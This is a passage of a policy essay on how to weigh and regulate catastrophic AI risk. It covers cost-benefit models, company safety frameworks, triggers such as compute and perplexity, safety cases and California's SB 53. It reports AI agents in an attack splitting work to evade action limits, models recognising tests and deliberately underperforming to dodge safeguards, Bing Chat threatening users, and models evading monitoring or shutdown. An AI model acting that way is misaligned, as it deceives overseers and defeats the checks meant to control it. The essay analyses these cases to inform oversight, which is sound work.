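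The objection still applies to anyone who makes up a probability. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic offers some protection, because evidence must support at least part of the proposed mechanism. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for the early steps of a catastrophe caused by AI agents, but the case for the later steps relies much more on guesses about future systems.

### What is it worth to remove a 1% risk?

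A risk of 1% is large enough to change the calculation completely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the economics of ordinary safety rules to AI. The $10 million figure, called the value of a statistical life, reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. For a 1% risk, the value to each person is

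1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

This is more than the American economy produces per person in a year, about $85,000. If the danger would come only once in the next 20 years, each person could spread the cost by paying $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He does not argue that 4% was the right amount.

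The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but real spending would remove only some of it. Jones therefore built a model to find the share of GDP at which another dollar spent on safety does as much good as a dollar spent on ordinary consumption. His main case assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now. It also assumes that half of that risk would remain however much was spent, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. People in the model care about their own lives but give no weight to future generations.

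Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The result changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
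| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People give modest weight to future generations | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

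Because of this cut-off, the model does not support spending on every conceivable danger. The equations put the cut-off at a risk of about 0.25% to 0.33% over the decade, so a 0.1% risk justifies no spending if the other main assumptions are unchanged. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100. Spread evenly, this is nearly 0.4% per decade, just above the cut-off. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade, far below it.

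Vredenburgh's problem of scope also applies to the model. A single 2% risk justifies spending 23.2% of GDP, but a government that split this risk into 100 risks of 0.02% and assessed each one separately would spend nothing on any of them.

The estimates of how well spending works are the weakest, because nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones reasonably tries many values, but they are guesses, not data. His result therefore supports the conditional claim that if AI poses a risk of around 1% and money can reduce it, the right amount to spend is large even for selfish people. It doesn't show what a government should buy, and it has no direct bearing on a ban, because Jones assumes in his model that companies will develop AI.

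### The costs of saying no

Precaution can also lead to deaths by delaying technologies that would have saved lives. Writing for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, Thierer (2023) argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that people should generally be free to develop new AI without asking permission. If the law banned AI until its developers had shown it to be harmless, people would pay higher prices, lose jobs and never see some useful products. They would also learn less, because people often discover how to make a technology safer by using it and correcting mistakes.

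This is a good argument against the burden of proof in the *Wingspread Statement*, but it has little force against Principle 15, which covers only cost-effective measures. Thierer himself accepts that some uses with serious risks, such as widespread automated policing with facial recognition, may need a more precautionary approach. People also can't learn from mistakes unless they survive them and hear about them. The public learned a great deal from the attack on Hugging Face because the damage was limited and OpenAI eventually let outsiders investigate. The argument for trial and error therefore also supports making companies report their errors.

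Bostrom makes a more radical case about the cost of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that with superintelligence they could live for about 1,400 more, the average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence at once, with a chance x that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

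(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let p₀ be the risk of launching now, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best delay is

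t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. People should wait for as long as safety work is lowering the risk faster than ordinary deaths are using up the benefit. The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
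| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's simpler models, waiting is pointless if safety work achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very quickly. The longest delays are best when progress is between these extremes. In his more elaborate models, the best policy is often to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. When he adds safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system passes and wait if it keeps failing.

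These models count only people who are alive today, and someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay. In an online discussion of the paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to such criticism that he would not defend this narrow view as the correct one, only as part of a more complete view. The paper does not endorse any particular policy.

Haggstrom thinks policymakers may overlook such qualifications. He also objects that most people would not accept a large risk of dying soon for a chance at a thousand-year life, and that nobody should take this gamble for them without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery fails here because a patient can consent to an operation and is the only one who dies if it goes wrong, whereas a few companies or governments would be making the decision about superintelligence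 for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests also conflict, since the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch than the young and healthy.

The case against delay also barely applies to most rules for present systems. A company can monitor its agents and still use them to look for new drugs. Even a rule that slowed its research by 1% would delay it by only about four days a year. Thousands of people whom an earlier cure would have saved might die in that time, which is a real loss but a small one compared with a 1% risk to everyone alive.

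### Acting early or acting late

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which waiting too long for evidence is dangerous but acting too early may lock in rules that don't work.

Both mistakes are easy to make with AI. A law passed in January 2026 that judged models by METR's time horizons would have been hard to apply by May, when the best models exceeded what the test could measure. But if a government waited for METR to show that agents could defeat a determined attempt to shut them down, it would already have lost control by the time it acted.

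Some people expect an accident to persuade the public that the danger is real, but it would have to be bad enough to change people's minds and not so bad that nobody could respond to it. Vredenburgh points out that slowly accumulating risks may produce no such warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but they could borrow from one another whenever one ran short, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. Vredenburgh also objects on moral grounds that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope that an accident would win support for a ban would be using the victims merely as a means.

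### How much evidence should policymakers demand?

Seventeen researchers argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that "highly committal" policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence, because a law that misunderstands the risk may do more harm than good. They call for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. They also propose agreeing in advance on which responses should follow from which findings. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appeared.

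Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting that evidence. Companies control much of the relevant information and have reasons to withhold it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly warn companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a court might later see the documents.

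We can also learn little from the evidence about disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and engineers had disregarded safety warnings partly because of the earlier successes.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison shows that an industry can misuse a reasonable request for evidence, but it doesn't show that researchers who ask for evidence about AI are doing so. Casper and colleagues' more specific complaint is that five of the original article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose.

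The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering the most capable models with a government, assessing risks, reporting incidents, documenting how to shut a model down and protecting employees who report violations. Bommasani and colleagues also favour more transparency, incident reporting and possibly a registry, and they apply their high standard of evidence only to highly committal policies.

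People still disagree about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the harm from registering a few models unnecessarily "practically negligible", which is fair for registration alone. But fifteen requirements together could burden a small company, and Bostrom warns that box-ticking can crowd out work that reduces risk. Proponents of a process rule should therefore have to show that it produces information somebody uses.

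Policymakers also have to decide what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts predictions, simulations, comparisons with past cases and tests in which experts try to make a system fail, as well as harms that have already happened. This seems right for existential risk, since there can be no data from past human extinctions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that without past data any estimate of the risk from highly advanced AI is meaningless. If so, an estimate that the risk is negligible is meaningless too, and policymakers have even more reason to pay for better information.

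### Which measures pass?

A measure is easier to justify in advance if it costs little, can be reversed and provides information about the danger. To see why information matters so much, suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology will do 100 units of harm unless the government bans it. A ban would prevent the harm but cost 20 units, which is more than the expected harm of 10. A reporting rule costs 1 unit and may reveal whether the danger is real while a ban can still prevent the harm.

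| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 |
| Ban now | 20 |
| Require reports, and ban only if they show that the danger is real | 3 |
| The same, but the warning comes in time only half the time | 7 |
| The same, but nobody acts on the warning | 11 |

The reporting rule is better than both alternatives even if it gives a timely warning only half the time. But it is worse than doing nothing if nobody acts on what it reveals. That risk is real, since OpenAI's staff received an alert in June 2026 and let the agents continue.

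The answer also depends on the size of the harm. If the danger would do 1,000 units of harm and the warning still came in time in only half of cases, the average loss would be 52 units under the reporting rule and 20 under an immediate ban, so the ban would be better. For a harm as large as extinction, relying on reports therefore makes sense only if people have good reason to expect a warning in time. They have some reason now, because METR found in the spring that companies could probably shut down a rogue deployment once they made it a priority. That reason will weaken as agents get better at hiding and resisting shutdown.

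Monitoring AI agents, reporting incidents and letting outsiders test internal models all do well by these standards. A government can drop any of these requirements if the danger turns out to be small. For slow-moving harms, Vredenburgh suggests something like the stress tests that central banks introduced after the 2008 crisis, which show how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. A city could similarly test whether its hospitals would keep working through a long cyberattack, and the results would be useful even if the attackers never used AI.

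Reversibility can also be a reason to delay a particular step. A company can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, but it can still release one it has delayed. A short delay while outsiders test whether the model could help with biological weapons therefore keeps both options open, although researchers and small companies have to wait to use it.

Bans are harder to justify because they usually give up much larger benefits and can be difficult to reverse. Even a temporary ban can become permanent if officials keep finding reasons to extend it. Bans can also limit what researchers learn, since they can't study systems that nobody is allowed to build. To justify a general ban on training better models, a government would need evidence that the danger was fairly likely or that a warning would probably come too late. It would also need a plausible plan to enforce the ban without causing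 something equally bad.

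## What should trigger a restriction?

Governments and companies can adopt cheap, reversible measures now, but someone still has to decide when stronger ones should begin. AI companies have mostly relied on if-then rules, which require a stated safeguard to be in place if a model reaches a stated ability. Such a rule works only if someone can tell when the condition has been met and then carries out the response, and both became harder in 2026.

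### How an if-then rule works

A rule might require a developer to block dangerous requests and protect its model from theft if the model can help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. The ability that triggers the rule is called a capability threshold, and a company's published set of such rules is its safety framework. Anthropic adopted its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version matched levels of ability to levels of safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on frameworks like this one.

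A restriction has to trigger before a model becomes dangerous, so developers need to set thresholds with some margin. Anthropic's early policy called for tests that would give warning while a dangerous model was still a sixfold increase in scale away. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed some of its tests to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. In the policy's first year, it also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The delay hardly matters, but leaving out those techniques can make a model look weaker than it is.

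### One threshold at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
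| Threshold | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI, or models could replace all the company's researchers | "High": like giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant. "Critical": fully automated AI research | AI progress speeds up substantially, or models could replace any team of AI researchers at Google |
| Test | Comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much | Automated tests, with closer study by experts where needed | Early-warning tests meant to trip before the threshold |
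| Response | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, reviewed risk reports | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until adequate safeguards are defined | Stronger security, and a safety case before wide use |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

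Anthropic's standard, a doubling in the speed of AI progress, is demanding because yearly gains multiply. If a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, it makes a ninefold gain. To double its speed, it would have to make two years' progress, an 81-fold gain, in one year. Doubling its researchers' output would not be enough to do this. OpenAI's Critical level is higher. One sign of it is that, for several months, new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. A company progressing three times as fast as before would meet Anthropic's standard but probably not OpenAI's.

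In November, Anthropic decided that it had crossed a threshold it had set for itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November, which based the decision on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expected from future models. A day earlier, the company's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing is about the company's progress, while the safety document's conclusion is about a single model. The decision also fits METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

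Crossing the line did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Some of the required work was already under way, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had completed one part in October, almost three months early. That part was an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters, which Anthropic compared with what outside bug hunters had found. But the policy's firmest promise of outside review applies to risk reports that cover a model over the threshold and leave out important information. If Anthropic keeps finding no individual model over the threshold, that promise may not apply, even though the company as a whole has crossed the line.

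### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had reached its older threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy and removed its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

Its main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy separates what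 the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Several companies are close together, so that condition will rarely hold.

The obvious criticism is that the new promise does not hold in a race, which is when a promise to pause would be most useful. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic dropped the pledge just as it was finding it harder to show that its models were below a threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes, in which a careful company pauses and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

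In Anthropic's defence, the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. OpenAI's framework similarly lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A company can also be cautious without a binding rule. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. But outsiders cannot base their plans on a decision that the company's managers are free to reverse, and a pause in releases does not stop training or internal use.

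### Four things a rule could measure

These frameworks rely mostly on judgements about a model's abilities. A rule could instead use something easier to count, and some of the possible measures are available earlier than others.

| Trigger | When someone can measure it | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | 10²⁶ operations |
| Measured capability | During or after training | Doubling the speed of AI research |
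| Degree of autonomy | When someone sets up an agent | A maximum number of actions without human involvement |
| Predictive ability | During or after the first stage of training | A log-perplexity of 0.70 |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Osogami gives a rule of thumb: multiply the number of adjustable parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and multiply the result by six. For Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, this gives

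6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is an attractive trigger because a company knows in advance how much it will use and can have safeguards ready on time. A very large training run would also be hard to hide, since it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

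Compute has become a poor guide to ability. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. A rule that looked at each model separately and started at 10²⁶ would therefore miss most of the year's Claude models. A rule covering any company that had ever trained one model above that threshold might still reach Anthropic, because some Claude models may have exceeded it.

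Legislators could lower the threshold, but that would help only for a while. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a tenth as many in just over two years. A low threshold also covers the wrong models, such as Llama 3.1, which took well over 10²⁵ operations to train but has long been much less capable than the leading models.

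Training compute also leaves out the computing power an agent uses while it works. Osogami considers limiting that too, but sees several problems. Researchers know less about how it affects ability, several people can run the same agent in parallel, and one run can save results for another to use. Some agents may also keep learning as they work, which makes training harder to separate from use.

### Measured capability

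Testing what a model can do seems more sensible, since ability is closer to what people fear. But the results are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. Suppose a safeguard applies to any model that completes at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that could complete 70% of them, but recognised 40% of the tasks as tests and deliberately failed those, would score 42% and avoid the safeguard.

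The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) says that AI abilities and behaviour that undermine human control, such as recognising tests, are a major challenge to safety testing in practice. It also warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to check the AI overseer. An AI evaluator that shares a model's training may also share its blind spots.

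A high score is still good evidence of ability, because a model that lacks the ability can only get one by cheating. A low score is weaker evidence, and it gets weaker as models become more capable. Testers can partly correct for this by training a copy of the model to do its best on similar tasks, or by making tests look more like ordinary work. They can also lower the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 40% would have triggered a restriction on the model, but also on one that did its best and could complete only 40% of the tasks.

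Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This avoids tying a rule to a test that will become too easy for models within months, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed the threshold. For example, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but there was no agreed test that could settle the question.

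### Degree of autonomy

Osogami proposes limiting how many consecutive actions an AI agent can take without human involvement, because a model's dangerous capabilities matter less if nobody lets it act alone. Operators can count an agent's actions without understanding everything it might affect, so this limit is easier to apply than a rule based on the agent's effects. Osogami argues that nobody can be certain that sequences of thousands or millions of actions are safe enough, and that the law should prohibit them.

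Boddy and Joseph propose measuring agency inside the model by training simple detectors, called probes, to find the patterns of internal activity that go with persistence, independence and fixed preferences. Software could then strengthen or weaken these patterns while the model runs. An agent running a power grid, for example, might be set to keep working through obstacles but have little independence and few fixed preferences. Regulators could set different limits for different industries, with an absolute ceiling for all of them, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher settings.

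The idea is appealing because it targets persistence, the tendency that makes agents dangerous. But it is untested, and companies would have a strong reason to resist it, since persistence is much of what customers pay for. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack to be persistent.

That attack also shows how agents could get around a limit on consecutive actions. The agents shared notes and took over one another's work, so each could have stayed below a limit while the group carried out a very long plan. Osogami raises a similar problem with limits on computing power, since one run can use what another has stored. A workable limit would have to cover all the agents that share notes as a group, so someone would first have to identify them.

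### Predictive ability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another trigger in November 2026. The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three fragments that came next in a text. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely fragments. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

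Researchers usually report the logarithm, also called the pretraining loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the figures OpenAI released. The last two columns convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct fragment (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
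| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike most benchmarks, perplexity has remained useful as models improved. It also reflects gains from better methods, which a compute limit does not account for.

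However, a difference of only 0.15 separates GPT-4 from a model that could do groundbreaking mathematics, so a limit would need careful measurement. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains, so other companies can't simply run the same test. Pachocki acknowledges that comparing companies is difficult. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared dataset.

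Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to an even larger gap, between GPT-4o and o3.

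Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. If the same were true of the leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the estimate would hold for those models, especially once a limit pushed companies to put all their effort into other methods.

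Kaplan also objects that if only pretraining had a limit, companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A perplexity limit could therefore lead to models that are weaker after pretraining but end up behaving worse.

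Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat the measure with almost no downside, by changing training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any fragment containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Someone would have to inspect the training methods and data, and Pachocki doesn't name anyone to do this in the proposal.

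Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better methods during a limit without using them, so AI ability could jump if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. They still favour a limit, because the benefit of extra time may outweigh the harm of a later jump, and companies could improve the standard as they went along. That seems right if perplexity is one measure among several. Kaplan would also track ability after all training, skill at evading monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly, but the first two again face the problem of models that recognise tests.

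### How much risk is acceptable?

Every trigger depends on how much risk people should accept before a restriction applies. Other industries have put numbers on this. Aviation regulators in America and Europe expect any system failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this limit from accident records. Airliners used to have a serious accident about once in a million hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than one accident caused by faulty systems in ten million hours, and divided that allowance among roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures.

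A common goal for nuclear power is less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 reactor-years, or 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year. With about 400 reactors worldwide, a rate right at that limit would mean about one such accident every 25 years.

Engineers calculate the aviation figure from the failure rates of an aircraft's parts. If two independent hydraulic systems each have a one-in-30,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is about one in 900 million. Nobody could confirm the figure from flight hours alone, because being 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without one.

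No one can do a comparable calculation for AI. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and companies replace their models every few months, before anyone has much experience with them. Copies of a model tend to fail together, so adding a second copy as a check gives much less protection than adding a second hydraulic system. A model may also work around the check, which a hydraulic pump can't do. It is also unclear whether to measure risk per model, per year or per run of an agent, and each would give a very different number.

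The existing figures would not transfer to extinction anyway. A 10⁻⁴ yearly chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 deaths a year on average, and a one-in-a-million chance still amounts to 8,000. The AI experts' median forecast of extinction in the 2022 tournament is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, four times the maximum the nuclear industry aims for in the yearly chance of an accident that most people nearby would survive. The superforecasters' median is about half that maximum. These forecasts are too rough to base enforceable limits on, but even the lower one would be alarming in other industries.

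Anthropic doesn't set a numerical limit on risk. Its policy requires it to explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify the risks, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the total risk from the industry is high, the company may still go ahead by arguing that its own models add little, but its board and the trust that helps oversee it must then approve. Suppose the industry poses a 5% risk of catastrophe. If any one company left, its rivals would take its place, and the risk would fall only to 4.9%. Every company could then truthfully report that it adds very little, and the risk would stay at 5%. A limit on total risk would have to come from someone with authority over all the companies.

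### Safety cases

Without a reliable number, many people in AI safety want developers to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which claim fails if some of the evidence is wrong. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

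The argument that a model is safe has to change as models improve. For sabotage by a model, Anthropic expects that a developer can at first rely mostly on the model being incapable of irreversible damage. Once that is no longer clear, the developer has to show that it restricts and monitors the model well enough to stop sabotage, or that the model has no tendency to attempt it. Each argument is harder to prove than the one before it. Evidence of inability comes from the model failing at hard tasks, but to show that the model wouldn't attempt sabotage, a developer needs evidence about what it would do in situations nobody has tested.

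Anthropic's August *Risk Report* is close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims and lists what could prove them wrong. One claim is that the company has considered enough of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but can't count as independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

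A safety case can look thorough and still fail. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review three years later found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An AI company with billions of dollars depending on a release has at least as much reason to assume its system is safe.

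Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be harder to manipulate than a promise to write a good safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. But a perplexity score doesn't show why a system is safe. Compute, perplexity or the speed of AI research could instead determine when a company must submit a safety case, and outside reviewers could decide whether it is good enough. Because numerical triggers are easy to get around, they should be strict enough to catch many models that turn out to be harmless. That would be tolerable if the first consequence were a review rather than a ban.

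Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Under its current policy, outside reviewers get a nearly complete version of some risk reports and can publish their disagreement, but they can't stop a model.

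## What do laws and public institutions already require?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires an AI company to get permission before training a powerful model or using one internally. The laws mostly require companies to write down how they manage risk, follow what they wrote and report certain accidents. The US government has gone further with a few models, under rules it has not published. It forced one company to withdraw two models and got another to limit a release. But its powers are strongest when a model is released, and the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test.

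### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill. He objected that it set strict standards for models based on their size, regardless of whether they would be used in risky settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the law as much narrower and "very light-touch".

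California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The bill, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the incident involves the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

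Fifty deaths is far below a global catastrophe, so the law covers many disasters that would never threaten humanity. But the harm has to come from a single incident, so the law leaves out the slow erosion that Kasirzadeh and others describe.

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for dangerous abilities, what safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of its catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders were involved. The state doesn't approve the framework or the model, so a company can comply with the law by setting weak standards and meeting them.

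SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable only until the company revises them, which it can do if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause the month after the law took effect.

The law requires a framework to cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't check whether a company has taken the assessments seriously.

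After a "critical safety incident", a developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the same office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
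- a loss of control causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can occur before anyone has been hurt. That kind of deception doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to elicit it, which is sensible, since a company would otherwise have to report its own safety research. Companies also don't have to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold. By Kaplan's figures, most of the year's Claude models are below it.

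A company that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company subject to the full set of duties, and a trivial sum for OpenAI or Google. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

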